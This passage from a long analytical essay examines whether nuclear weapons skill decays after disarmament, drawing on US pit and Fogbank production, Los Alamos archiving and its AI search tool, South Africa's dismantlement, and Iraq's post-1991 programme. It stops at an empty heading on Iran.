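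A general shortage of money is not a convincing explanation, because GAO puts the modernisation of the complex at roughly $200 billion over two decades. But the sites compete for funds. In April 2026 Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina complained that the Energy Department had moved $149 million from Savannah River to pit work at Los Alamos, according to Defense Daily's *Graham Criticizes DoE Reprogramming Of Savannah River Funds*. NNSA's federal workforce, which oversees the contractors who run the sites, also fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in about a year, as Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%* reported in October 2026.

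Legal and political steps also take time. In 2026 the agency held public hearings on a draft environmental study comparing its two-site plan with making all 80 pits at one site. The agency argued that Congress had limited its choices by ordering it to pursue production at both sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*.

Safety rules slow the daily work too. In *The knowledge issue* (2026), a writer for Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine describes trying out the training. She spent about 20 minutes on checks before she could put her hands in a glovebox, in a practice room that contained no plutonium.

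Los Alamos has to train almost all its pit workers from scratch, which is evidence of lost skill. No other American site makes pits, so it cannot hire people who have done the work elsewhere. Its training academy, which opened in 2020, has taught nearly 1,000 people to use gloveboxes and handle fissile material. After they qualify, experienced colleagues teach them the particular process they will work on. Savannah River is building a mock plant without nuclear material so its workers can practise before the real one opens, according to Defense Daily's *Early Equipment Delivery Advances Savannah River Pit Production Training Facility*.

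This training must take a good deal of time, but the audits do not identify it as what is holding up production. That is only moderate evidence that skill isn't the bottleneck, because GAO checks schedules, budgets and contracts, and an auditor can spot an undelivered glovebox more easily than a workforce still making beginners' mistakes. Problems of skill and equipment also overlap, since gloveboxes may be hard to buy partly because few companies have had a reason to keep making them.

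The 35 years between the closure of Rocky Flats and the first W87-1 pit are a poor guide to how long a rearming state would need. For much of that time the United States was not trying to make many pits, because it had thousands of old ones. Los Alamos made its first pits in 1945, about two years after it opened. A government that feared an attack would probably not hold years of hearings or wait for the safest equipment.

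### What a country that had stopped would lack

The United States has had trouble making Fogbank and pits again even though its weapons complex never closed. The Fogbank team could call on three weapons laboratories, commercial firms and a surviving pilot plant. The pit makers have designers to consult, plutonium in storage, finished pits from the old plant and an enormous budget. A state that had given up all of this would find the same tasks harder, and its delays may well be longer than the American ones.

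In another respect, the American cases exaggerate the difficulty. The United States is trying to reproduce parts of very sophisticated warheads so exactly that it can be sure the warheads still work without exploding one. A simple fission bomb does not need Fogbank. A state willing to conduct a nuclear test could try the purer material in one, or choose a design that tolerated more variation. So these cases are better evidence about restoring a modern arsenal than about building a first crude weapon.

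### Saving the records

When Rocky Flats closed, its staff packed up its reports, laboratory notebooks, drawings and welding procedures. Coggeshall recounts that hundreds of boxes went to a vault in Denver and were nearly forgotten. Los Alamos now uses these records. Jason Kritter, who runs its weapons data division, says that Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that this helps the laboratory make better decisions about pits today. The pit makers are much better off than the Fogbank team, which had few records to work from.

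Los Alamos National Laboratory set up the National Security Research Center in 2019 as a research archive. It holds tens of millions of items dating back to the wartime project. The laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes six digitisation labs there. A recently added scanner should do the work of eight to ten ordinary ones.

Such a collection is hard to search, and Los Alamos has begun using AI to do it. A tool called Terrier searches more than two million classified documents, including some from Rocky Flats. Its developers first interviewed weapons experts and mapped the concepts they used and the connections between them. They planned to link each document to this map, but calculated that cataloguing eight decades of documents would take one person about 2,000 years. Older software for reading scanned pages made too many errors to do the cataloguing well.

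In the past two years they have rescanned documents with better software and used large language models to summarise them and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Users can ask a chatbot questions and follow up on its answers. It returns results from the documents instead of a general answer, which should limit made-up information. The laboratory launched the chatbot recently, and its magazine gives no figures for how often it finds the right document. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, says that human cataloguing would be better if there were time.

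Terrier preserves explicit knowledge. It can find what somebody wrote down and perhaps bring together documents that no single reader would have connected. No document would have explained why the Fogbank impurity mattered. Old purchase orders or batch results might have contained clues, but someone would have had to suspect the ingredients before asking about them.

Recorded interviews come a little closer to capturing skill. Over eight years the laboratory has filmed more than 100 sessions in which employees, many close to retirement, explain how they worked and why they made particular decisions. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, says that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". The team designing the new W93 warhead is also recording the reasons for its decisions as it works, which could spare its successors confusion like that over the B61 requirement.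 These efforts make some tacit knowledge explicit, but only the part that experts can put into words and know is important enough to mention.

Kritter writes that mentors must pass on the lessons that are missing from manuals and databases. The magazine's writer learned to hold objects in a glovebox from a trainer who had worked in gloveboxes for 19 years. He put his hands in beside hers and showed her the grip. More than half of the laboratory's staff have been there for less than five years, so such trainers have many people to teach.

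This work makes it less likely that the bomb can be uninvented. McNamara doubted that old documents would mean much to readers who had not been there, but a search tool that lets newcomers ask follow-up questions may make that problem less severe. If the United States disarmed but kept the archive and its software, a later generation would start with far more help than Khariton or Penney had. It would still lack experienced trainers until some of its own workers had learned the job by doing it.

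## South Africa after it dismantled its arsenal

South Africa is the only country that has made its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, so its experience is the closest thing to a trial of complete disarmament. In the early 1990s it shredded the records of its bomb programme, while most of the people who had built the bombs were in mid-career. American laboratories are in roughly the opposite position, trying to preserve their written records as their weapons specialists retire.

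### Six simple bombs

The programme began in 1971 as research into nuclear explosives for mining and construction. South Africa was already a major uranium producer, and an American company had supplied it with a research reactor in 1965. Officials and agencies have given dates from 1973 to 1978 for the decision to build weapons, according to *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999). By 1989 the country had six bombs that an aircraft could carry and part of a seventh. All were of the gun type, like the Hiroshima bomb. *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, from the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, lists the choice of a simple, cheap design among the reasons the programme succeeded, along with the country's uranium expertise, arms industry, knowledgeable staff and network of foreign suppliers.

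Few people worked on the bombs themselves. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts the workforce at about 70 in the early 1980s and 230 in 1989, and estimates that 400 people took part over the programme's lifetime. Barletta and Ellington give much higher figures, about 1,000 people in total and 400 at the peak. The Pretoria count leaves out enrichment plant staff and others who contributed indirectly, which probably explains most of the difference. By either count, the programme was much smaller than wartime Los Alamos.

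Unlike in most other programmes, the production of enriched uranium clearly set the pace in South Africa, where the designers were ready first. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Board, which ran the first phase, told the prime minister that it could build a nuclear explosive. By August 1977 it had a device that was complete except for the enriched uranium. The country's pilot enrichment plant did not produce enough for a device until November 1979. A chemical reaction inside the plant had shut it down in August 1979, and it delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981.

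South Africa never carried out a confirmed nuclear test. It dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert, but a Soviet satellite spotted the site in July 1977 and the government abandoned it under international pressure. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash near the southern tip of Africa that looked like a small nuclear explosion. President Carter's panel of scientists thought it was probably something else, but the CIA and several other agencies disagreed. South Africa denied responsibility. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, pointed out that the country did not have a device complete with its uranium until two months after the flash.

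At first the designers had little confidence in their calculations and thought they needed a full test to check them. According to the University of Pretoria, laboratory experiments on chain reactions gradually persuaded them they could do without one.

This history weakens the claim that building a bomb always takes deep unwritten skill. Unlike the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, the South Africans had no tests to learn from and, as far as anyone has shown, no veterans of another country's programme to teach them. They did learn by doing, and many were already experienced engineers and scientists (half the recruits had worked for at least seven years before joining). But a few dozen people learning on the job for about six years is a much lower barrier than the interviews suggest. Nobody exploded any of the bombs, so they might have failed. However, the United States dropped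 the Hiroshima bomb, also a gun-type weapon, without first testing the design, so the South Africans' confidence in theirs was probably reasonable.

South Africa took much longer to make a weapon that a careful military would accept than to make its first device. Armscor, the state arms company, took over the work around 1980. It did not consider the Atomic Energy Board's device a "qualified" design, because nobody could be sure enough that it would explode when intended and not by accident. Armscor finished its first qualified production model in August 1987, ten years after the first device. Much of its effort went into safety, security and reliability. In the Pretoria survey, electrical and electronic engineers made up about 6 percent of the staff in the first phase and 25 percent of Armscor's staff. A state that wanted the same standard again would have to repeat a good deal of this work,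 but one that wanted only a crude device could skip most of it.

### Taking the bombs apart

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He told his senior advisers that South Africa could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear programme. The threat used to justify the bombs was also receding, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet power was collapsing. A committee of officials recommended dismantlement in November. The pilot enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and de Klerk issued the written order on 26 February.

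The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, reproduces Stumpf's summary of the instructions. Officials were to take the bombs apart, melt and recast the uranium, return it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, clean Armscor's buildings and convert them to other work. They were also to destroy the other components and all technical design and manufacturing information, and to advise on when South Africa should join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

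A July 1990 study gave de Klerk two options for dismantling the arsenal. He could have half of every bomb destroyed first, which would have disabled the whole arsenal early, or have the bombs dismantled one at a time. He chose the second, slower method, which left the country with a deterrent until the last bomb was gone. Wynand Mouton, a retired nuclear physicist whom de Klerk had appointed as independent auditor, thought this method would also help the staff get used to the decision to disarm.

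Armscor sent the recast uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation's site at Pelindaba at night. It posted military guards along the road at first, but withdrew them when local people began asking what was going on. Crews removed walls and dug out the concrete floor in the building where staff had worked the uranium, until radioactivity fell to the natural level. Armscor wanted to be able to deny that the programme had ever existed, and several people involved did not expect the government to reveal it.

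South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. The uranium from the last bomb did not reach Pelindaba until 5–6 September, so de Klerk was slightly wrong when he later said that the arsenal had gone before accession. All the uranium was there by 16 September, when South Africa's agreement to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections took effect.

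South Africa had dismantled its bombs by the time the first inspectors arrived in November 1991, but Armscor still had detailed design drawings, photographs of components and the major non-nuclear parts. It began destroying many of these only in 1992. For some months, South Africa was legally a non-nuclear state but still had the uranium, the drawings, many of the parts and much of the staff, so it could presumably have rebuilt a bomb very quickly.

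On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the six bombs and said that officials had destroyed all the hardware and design information. This was again slightly premature, because officials were still destroying less important parts in 1994. They destroyed the last papers on nuclear policy on the day of the speech. South African History Online's *The dismantlement of South Africa's nuclear weapons* (2011) estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents in all. This is a secondary account, so the number is best taken as rough.

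Some American and British officials thought that the white government wanted to avoid leaving a nuclear arsenal to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win the country's first democratic election. Most participants in the decision later denied this, and the surviving records are inconclusive. Whatever the motive, the Nuclear Weapon Archive argues that the shredding meant that a later government could not recreate the arsenal without repeating much of the research.

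That is probably too strong for the first few years. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered what happens when documents survive and designers die, but South Africa destroyed its documents while its designers were still alive. The British veterans of Los Alamos had compiled a useful manual from memory. If the South African government had decided in 1995 to rebuild, it could have called on most of a team that had built the same simple bomb several times. The missing papers might have delayed it by months, but probably not by many years.

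Some papers also survived. A commentary on ZNetwork, written during the debate over Iraq's weapons, reports that determined researchers had found traces of the programme in unlikely places, and adds that officials must have kept some records to manage the dismantlement. Such records would presumably be more useful to a historian than to a bomb designer.

### How inspectors checked a shredded history

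South Africa's disarmament had largely happened in secret before IAEA inspectors arrived to verify it. Their main task was to determine whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium, because an undeclared stock could supply material for a secret bomb. The evidence for this came from the enrichment plant, so the inspectors did not need the bomb drawings.

An enrichment plant separates uranium without creating or destroying any, so all the fissile uranium that enters must leave in the product or the waste, or stay in the equipment. If inspectors know how much natural uranium went in and can measure the waste and the declared product, they can calculate whether anything is missing. The Atomic Energy Corporation, which was separate from Armscor, still had accounting data for the plant. South African officials also gave the inspectors thousands of pages of documents to help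 them reconstruct the plant's history.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported "an apparent discrepancy" in South Africa's uranium figures and said imperfect accounting might be the cause. A year later it said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the enrichment plant could have made was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

In October 1992, before de Klerk's speech, inspectors also found physical evidence of experiments with fissile material in an abandoned building at Pelindaba. Unnamed sources said technicians had worked there on a more sophisticated bomb. After the speech, inspectors went through the former weapons sites between April and August 1993, and in July they watched Armscor fill the Kalahari test shafts with concrete. The IAEA's member states accepted the inspection results that September, and South African History Online reports that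 the agency confirmed them again in August 1994.

The uranium accounts give good reason to think that South Africa has no secret arsenal, but the IAEA is right to word its conclusion carefully, because the plant ran for more than a decade and a small error in its records could conceal some material. The IAEA could also establish much less about the programme's decisions than about its uranium. Historians still disagree about when the programme became military and how much foreign help it had, particularly from Israel. The ZNetwork commentary complains that the disclosures to the IAEA were never published and that former staff still felt bound to secrecy. These gaps in the history seem to have little bearing on whether the bombs are gone, but they make it harder to find out how the programme learned to make them.

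### Where the staff went

The staff still remembered their work after the shredding, but nobody systematically studied what became of these people until 2004. That year André Buys of the University of Pretoria interviewed former managers and sent a questionnaire to former staff of the two organisations that had worked directly on the explosives. Of the 258 recipients, 125 replied. He excluded seven who had not worked on the programme, leaving 118 of an estimated 400 who had.

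They were young, joining at about 30 on average and leaving at 37. More than half had university degrees and another third had technical diplomas, but only 11 percent had doctorates. When they left, 35 percent went straight to another firm, 32 percent transferred within the state nuclear or arms groups and 26 percent became unemployed. The rest retired or started businesses. Armscor's successor tried to convert the weapons plant to commercial work but failed, and the plant closed in 1993.

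A quarter of the respondents said that their next job was directly related to their old one, and 37.5 percent said that it was somewhat related. Only about a quarter thought they had special knowledge that became obsolete when the programme ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi had conceded that civilian industries would keep some of the skills a weapons programme needs, and this survey is rare direct evidence for that. But "somewhat related" is a broad category, and most engineers could presumably find some use for their experience.

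Income fell for 44 percent of the former staff surveyed, and the usual redundancy payment was less than four months' salary. Two-thirds said they felt a sense of loss and found it hard to return to ordinary work, although half were glad that the programme had ended (respondents could choose more than one answer). In March 1994 a group of 16 threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they received better terms, worth more than $1 million in total. Armscor went to court to silence them. Some later told Buys in private interviews that the threat had been a bluff.

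Only four respondents said they had received foreign job offers related to nuclear work or armaments. Buys concluded that the former staff had posed a moderate to high risk of spreading what they knew, but that, as far as he knew, none had done so. He suggested this was because they had passed strict security vetting, sympathised with the West, risked prosecution under South African law, and had each learned only what their own job required. Their narrow knowledge also limited what any one of them could have sold.

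The survey is better evidence about careers than about leaks. The study gives a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, and the respondents chose whether to reply. Buys could check that they resembled the full list only by comparing the numbers of men and women, which does not test whether they answered honestly. Only one person on the list had an overseas address, so anyone who had left to work abroad was likely to be missing. Anyone who had sold secrets would also be very unlikely to report it on a questionnaire.

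A bomb-maker who left the programme in 1991 at 37 would be 72 in 2026. A few of the youngest could still be working, but nobody is known to have taught successors the programme's unwritten skill, which must now be close to disappearing. South Africa is closer than any other former nuclear power to the situation MacKenzie and Spinardi described, and its drawings are gone too.

### The uranium that stayed

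South Africa kept the uranium from its bombs. Inspectors in the early 1990s found about 400 kg of weapon-grade uranium at Pelindaba. The Nuclear Weapon Archive also gives a total of about 1,500 kg of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 37 percent. Both figures can be right because the total includes less enriched material. Without the weapon-grade uranium, the remaining 1,100 kg has an average enrichment of slightly under 20 percent, the usual dividing line between low and highly enriched uranium. Treating the full 1,500 kg as bomb material would overestimate the weapon-grade stock almost fourfold.

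The 400 kg figure is old, and the amount today is probably smaller. In 1992 the Atomic Energy Corporation planned to start diluting some of the highly enriched uranium. The country's research reactor used highly enriched fuel until its conversion in 2008. Its medical isotope business also used highly enriched uranium, though by 2010 it was exporting isotopes made without it. Some of this uranium presumably came from the old stock. In 2011 South Africa returned 6.3 kg of spent fuel to the United States, but the Americans had supplied that uranium. NTI's current country profile says that South Africa still has highly enriched uranium, in civilian use and under IAEA safeguards, but gives no quantity. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2015 that South Africa had rejected repeated American demands to give up the material.

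Safeguards are meant to tell other governments if the state takes the uranium back, but they do not stop thieves. In November 2007 four armed men broke into Pelindaba, got into a control room and shot an off-duty worker, while guards stopped another group from entering elsewhere on the site. The intruders took no uranium, and police had made no arrests when NTI described the case some eight years later. South Africa has since spent millions of dollars on security. The break-in is worrying because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded, a group that stole its material might need far less skill than a national programme.

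### How South African engineers came to supply Libya

South African know-how spread abroad, but apparently not from the people who built the bombs. In 2004 investigators revealed that a South African company, Krisch Engineering, had supplied nuclear equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995. With another company, Tradefin Engineering, it had also supplied centrifuge equipment for Libya's weapons programme from 1999 to 2003. Both companies belonged to A. Q. Khan's network.

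One of the people involved, Johan Meyer, had worked for the Uranium Enrichment Corporation, the state body that built South Africa's enrichment plant. He resigned in 1980 to start his own business, then became a subcontractor to his former employer, making pipework for its plants. His accomplices were Gerhard Wisser, a German, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss, who both lived in South Africa and had long been associated with Krisch. A state witness said that Krisch had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear programme in the 1980s. The authorities successfully prosecuted some members of the ring, while others cooperated to avoid or reduce their punishment.

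These engineers had learned their trade by supplying a secret state programme that had to rely on private firms and foreign contacts for what it needed. The same workshops and contacts could serve other customers. South Africa's production plant did not use centrifuges, though its scientists studied them until 1991, so Meyer probably had general experience of precision pipework for uranium gas to offer, rather than a ready-made design.

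This trade began before South Africa disarmed. Meyer left the state's employment nine years before the bomb programme ended, and Krisch was supplying Pakistan while South Africa was still building its own bombs. The later closure of the enrichment plant may have made suppliers keener to find new customers.

The case also shows a gap in the reassuring part of the Pretoria study. Buys surveyed the people who worked directly on explosives but left out the enrichment staff and contractors, who were more numerous and whose knowledge was arguably more useful to Libya. A plan to stop know-how from spreading after disarmament would have to cover both the designers and the private firms that made pipes and valves, which may not have appeared on any list of weapons staff.

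### Pretorius: disarmament as a continuing choice

South Africa still has weapons-usable material and a nuclear industry, so its disarmament depends partly on successive governments wanting to remain disarmed. In *Staying the course* (2024), Joelien Pretorius, a political scientist at the University of the Western Cape, treats the irreversibility of South Africa's disarmament as a historical and political process that continued after the last bomb was dismantled. She uses the idea of path dependency, in which earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. In her account, a mixture of advantages, disadvantages and moral commitments has kept South Africa on its course and brought its policy to a kind of equilibrium.

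That equilibrium depends on a narrow view of irreversible disarmament. South African policymakers think they have done enough by taking the uranium out of military use and putting it under international safeguards. A broader view would include giving up the uranium and the right to enrich more. Pretorius argues that South Africa will go that far only as part of a coordinated move towards disarmament by the states that still have nuclear weapons.

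A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons. The ANC, which had long opposed the programme, took power in 1994, and its government helped persuade other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. South Africa also joined a treaty that keeps Africa free of nuclear weapons, and ratified the ban on nuclear tests in 1999 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether in 2019. Each step made building the bomb again more embarrassing and gave the country's diplomats more to lose. But South Africa refused throughout to hand over the uranium from its weapons, and by about 2015 its nuclear industry was lobbying to restart enrichment.

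The path-dependency argument could explain almost any outcome, because continued disarmament would count as the process continuing and rearmament as its reversal. The argument helps only if it identifies consequences that would deter a government from rearming. The political consequences seem real, but they have not been tested, because South Africa has faced nothing since 1990 like the threats its leaders perceived during the war in Angola. The past thirty-five years show that South Africa has not rearmed in the absence of a strong motive, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had one.

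### Could South Africa rebuild today?

South Africa could almost certainly build nuclear weapons again, given time. It still has weapon-grade uranium, unless it has diluted or used far more of the old stock than anyone has reported. It also has a nuclear power station, a research reactor, engineers who work with radioactive materials and an arms industry. Its government would know that a small South African team had once built a bomb with 1970s technology.

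South Africa no longer has the old plant, most of the drawings or a team with recent experience, so it would have to assemble new specialists. The first team took about six years from authorisation to build a device that was complete except for its uranium. A new team should be quicker because it would have better computers and would not need to consider other designs. A plausible guess for a crude device is one to three years, though the true figure could easily be lower or higher. A weapon as safe and reliable as Armscor's 1987 model would probably take considerably longer, and a larger arsenal would require a new enrichment plant.

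The main obstacles to South Africa rebuilding the bomb are probably legal and political, rather than a lack of engineering skill. The government would have to take uranium that the IAEA inspects, break several treaties and repeal or ignore its own law. Other states would probably find out well before it had a usable weapon, and they could respond with sanctions or worse. In Ritchie's terms, undoing South Africa's disarmament would be visible and politically costly, but not necessarily very slow.

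South Africa could rearm quickly mainly because it kept its enriched uranium. Enrichment was the slowest part of the original programme, and the country would not have to repeat it for a first bomb. If it diluted the remaining uranium, a new programme would have to begin with an enrichment plant, which would add years and be harder to hide. Diluting a few hundred kilograms of metal would probably have done more to prevent rearmament than shredding 12,000 documents did. The loss of skill would also slow a new programme, but mostly by adding to a delay that the uranium has already shortened.

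### What six bombs can show about thousands

South Africa shows that a government can give up a working arsenal without first being defeated in a war, and that inspectors can be reasonably confident it has done so even if they arrive after the weapons have been dismantled. Some of the conditions that made this possible would be missing elsewhere. The weapons staff were about 1 percent of Armscor's workforce, so few careers depended on the bombs. No neighbour had nuclear weapons. The programme was secret, so the public had not come to think of it as protection, and the government that gave it up expected to lose power.

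Inspectors would also find it harder to rule out a hidden stock in a state with a larger nuclear program. The IAEA spent about a year on a discrepancy in the accounts of one pilot plant. A state that had run many larger plants since the 1940s would have much bigger uncertainties in its records, and an error of a fraction of a percent could represent enough material for several bombs.

A country with a large arsenal would probably lose more skill than South Africa did. South Africa built gun-type bombs, the design that depends least on unwritten skill, so it is a poor test of the effects that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted. If the United States stopped weapons work for thirty-five years, it would have much more trouble making Fogbank or a modern primary again. But if it had kept its uranium, it could instead build a bomb as simple as South Africa's.

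## What inspections and bombing left behind in Iraq and Iran

South Africa chose to give up its bombs. In Iraq and Iran, outsiders destroyed or removed equipment, material and people while the state still wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Both governments tried to save what they could, as a nuclear power that disarmed reluctantly might do. Because neither is known to have finished a bomb, the two cases are poor evidence of how long the skills behind a working arsenal last. They are more useful for studying what a government can hide and what happens to a team that has lost its project.

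### What Iraq could buy

In the 1980s Iraq had oil money and willing foreign suppliers, so it is a good test of whether a state can buy equipment instead of learning skills. Much of the evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. Its findings are in a 2004 report by Charles Duelfer, Special Advisor to the American Director of Central Intelligence (DCI).

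Iraq began formal work on uranium enrichment in 1982 but took serious steps towards a weapon only from about 1987. The centrifuge team had the specifications in a 1960 report by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe. Carrigan says these helped, but the team still progressed slowly. In August 1988 German engineers came to Baghdad with European design data, which the Iraqis copied at once. More Germans followed, along with documents based on the technology of Urenco, the European enrichment company. Iraq also signed contracts with European firms for critical equipment and the means to make key parts.

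When the programme ended in early 1991, it employed several thousand people and had one centrifuge running on a test stand. A second method, which separates uranium with large electromagnets, had yielded micrograms. Iraqi scientists were still working on a first-generation weapon design, which they intended to turn into a device that a missile could carry. Iraq told the inspectors in October 1991 that it had done basic calculations and some explosives tests, according to the UN Security Council's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991). Work on casting uranium metal had barely begun, and the few trial pieces were of poor quality.

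After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a "crash programme" to turn highly enriched fuel from its research reactors into a single bomb, though the fuel was under international safeguards. Using this fuel should have removed the longest delay, since most of the enrichment was already done. But the Iraqis still couldn't recover the uranium from the fuel on the scale they needed, had too few centrifuges to enrich it further, and had no finished weapon to put it in. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judges that they could not have completed the project before 1991.

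Iraq had evidently bought machines and drawings faster than it could use them. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis, but the test was short. The centrifuge team had the German designs for about two and a half years before the war, and an embargo cut Iraq off from its suppliers for the last few months. In those circumstances, a single working machine is not obviously a bad result. The case is also harder to interpret because the German visitors presumably brought experience as well as documents. On Hymans's view, a ruler who governed by threats could have got much the same result even from a well-trained staff.

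Outsiders do not know exactly how far Iraq had got, which the Washington Institute calls the most significant gap in the inspectors' knowledge. An IAEA account reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy attributes the uncertainty about weapon design and centrifuges to missing documents. Any estimate of how many months Iraq was from a bomb in 1991 is therefore partly a guess.

### What the bombs missed

In the 1991 war, coalition aircraft bombed nearly all the key sites where Iraq processed nuclear material or researched weapons. But the coalition had not found the centrifuge research centre at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, or the site of the planned centrifuge plant, so it attacked neither. Its bombs damaged Al Athir, where Iraq planned to develop and assemble weapons, but outsiders learned the site's purpose only after the war.

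Inspectors found much of the rest, despite considerable resistance. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, concealed most of the programme. At the end of May the programme's head, Hussein Kamel, who was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ordered staff to collect any documents and equipment that showed violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and move them out of the inspectors' reach. He also told them to leave at least one full set of the nuclear papers with a senior scientist. That summer the inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines, and Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. In September they seized documents about the weapon itself. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq still maintained until 21 October that Al Athir was a centre for producing materials.

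The IAEA demolished Al Athir in 1992, and the highly enriched reactor fuel left the country. Iraq released another large batch of documents after August 1995, when Kamel fled abroad and could have described them. The IAEA (2003) later reported to the Security Council that by October 1997 there was no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapon-grade material.

Bombing stopped the work quickly, but it could only hit targets the planners knew about. The inspectors had years to compare documents, question people and return to suspicious buildings. They had this access because Iraq had lost the war and had to accept their presence. They could not take away the experience of several thousand employees.

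### Twelve years of trying to keep a team

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it "progressively decayed" afterwards, even though the government made a real effort to keep the people it would need.

Iraq formally dissolved the weapons project in March 1992 and moved its scientists, often in whole groups, into state companies that did military and industrial work. One scientist said the aim was to keep them together for a future weapons programme. A later head of those companies, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, said staff went where their skills fitted, and the investigators found no clear evidence either way. Some staff kept using skills from the weapons project. Its chemists, for example, went to a company called Ibn Sina and purified industrial chemicals by methods similar to those for processing uranium.

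Other staff went to universities and took equipment with them. A laboratory from the electromagnetic plant ended up in Baghdad University's college of education. At least one university turned down equipment because inspectors might find it.

Iraq found it harder to keep its scientists as sanctions ruined the economy. A former scientist at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission told the Iraq Survey Group that many colleagues left in 1999 because of poor conditions, until Saddam raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. By then Iraq had more money from oil sales under a UN programme. In 2000 Saddam began asking Huwaysh about the welfare of the former weapons staff, whom he called "my people". He also encouraged the universities to work with the military companies, which sponsored about 40 university research projects in 1997 and about 3,200 in 2002.

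These projects did not necessarily produce much. Amir al-Sadi, a former scientific adviser to Saddam, told investigators that Iraqi science had declined under sanctions, and that the younger generation could not tell the difference between showing that an idea works and being able to manufacture it. His example was a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force. He thought it ridiculous as an air defence weapon and suspected that someone had invented it to get funding. Khalid Ibrahim Said, who had led nuclear weapon design before 1991, ran one rail gun project, and the group thought that his work might, with much more development, have been useful for weapons research.

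Al-Sadi's complaint is about the kind of judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi say young designers learn from older ones. Iraq had kept many of its older designers, but they had no weapons programme in which to teach. But Al-Sadi is only one witness, and senior scientists in many countries say similar things about the young.

The workshops had deteriorated too. By 2001 the machine tools at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, were working badly or not at all, and the commission ordered replacements. Huwaysh suspected that Saddam wanted high-precision machines for a new weapons programme. But the employees who had chosen the machines called them cheap and likely to break, and a former vice president of the commission said they were meant to restore a basic research capability. Iraq had also declared the machines to the UN, which makes Huwaysh's suspicion less convincing.

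The Iraq Survey Group's finding that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme is probably right, even though former Iraqi officials had good reason to deny any such work to their American questioners. American intelligence agencies had judged before the war that Iraq could have a bomb by the end of the decade, and the investigators worked for governments that had invaded partly because they believed the programme was being rebuilt. The finding therefore embarrassed the investigators' own governments.

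Its finding about decay is less certain, because nobody asked the old team to build anything in 2003 and so nobody measured how much they had forgotten. Duelfer told senators only that the time Iraq would need for a weapon "tended to increase for the duration of the sanctions" (The Washington Times, 2004). Lost buildings, uranium and skill all contributed to that delay, as did a wrecked economy. An official of Iraq's new science ministry told reporters that "there was nothing left" to revive, according to Dawn, but his government had an interest in closing the subject.

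Most of Iraq's weapons staff were still alive and of working age after twelve years. If their collective skill had faded, then disuse and dispersal can erode some of a team's skill long before its members die, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's estimate of two generations may be too long for a small team that never finished its first weapon. But even if the staff had forgotten nothing, Iraq would have had to replace its enrichment plants before it could build a bomb. The loss of plants and material is enough to explain most of the extra time.

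### Blueprints in a garden

Some of the explicit knowledge survived in private hands. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, hid a complete set of workable blueprints and several centrifuge parts at his home in 1991 and gave them to coalition forces in 2003. He said that Kamel had approved this, that Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed the order in 1992, and that nobody contacted him about it afterwards. But Al-Sadi said that any scientist who kept such things at home was acting alone. A second scientist hid reports, patents and components from the electromagnetic programme near his house, choosing items that would be useful in a restart.

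More than seven years of inspections had not turned up either collection, so a disarmament plan that depended on finding every copy would have failed. That failure would have mattered less because the blueprints were not enough on their own. According to the Special Advisor to the DCI, Iraq would also have had to redevelop its manufacturing methods, build thousands of centrifuges, produce tons of uranium gas to feed them and learn to run a plant. Jamal Jafar, who had designed one of the machines, didn't think such an effort was possible in Iraq in 2002.

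South Africa shredded its drawings but kept its uranium, and it would still be much closer to a weapon today than Iraq was in 2003. The uranium is only part of the reason, since South Africa had also built complete bombs and Iraq had not.

Saddam seems to have still wanted nuclear weapons after Iraq had lost most of the means of making them. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he wanted to recreate his banned weapons once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered, mainly because he feared Iran. The evidence is mixed, since Huwaysh also quoted him as saying that Iraq had no such intention if the Security Council kept its side of the bargain. If the group is right, Iraq stayed disarmed for twelve years because Saddam put ending sanctions first, not because its skills had decayed.

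### Iran after two wars

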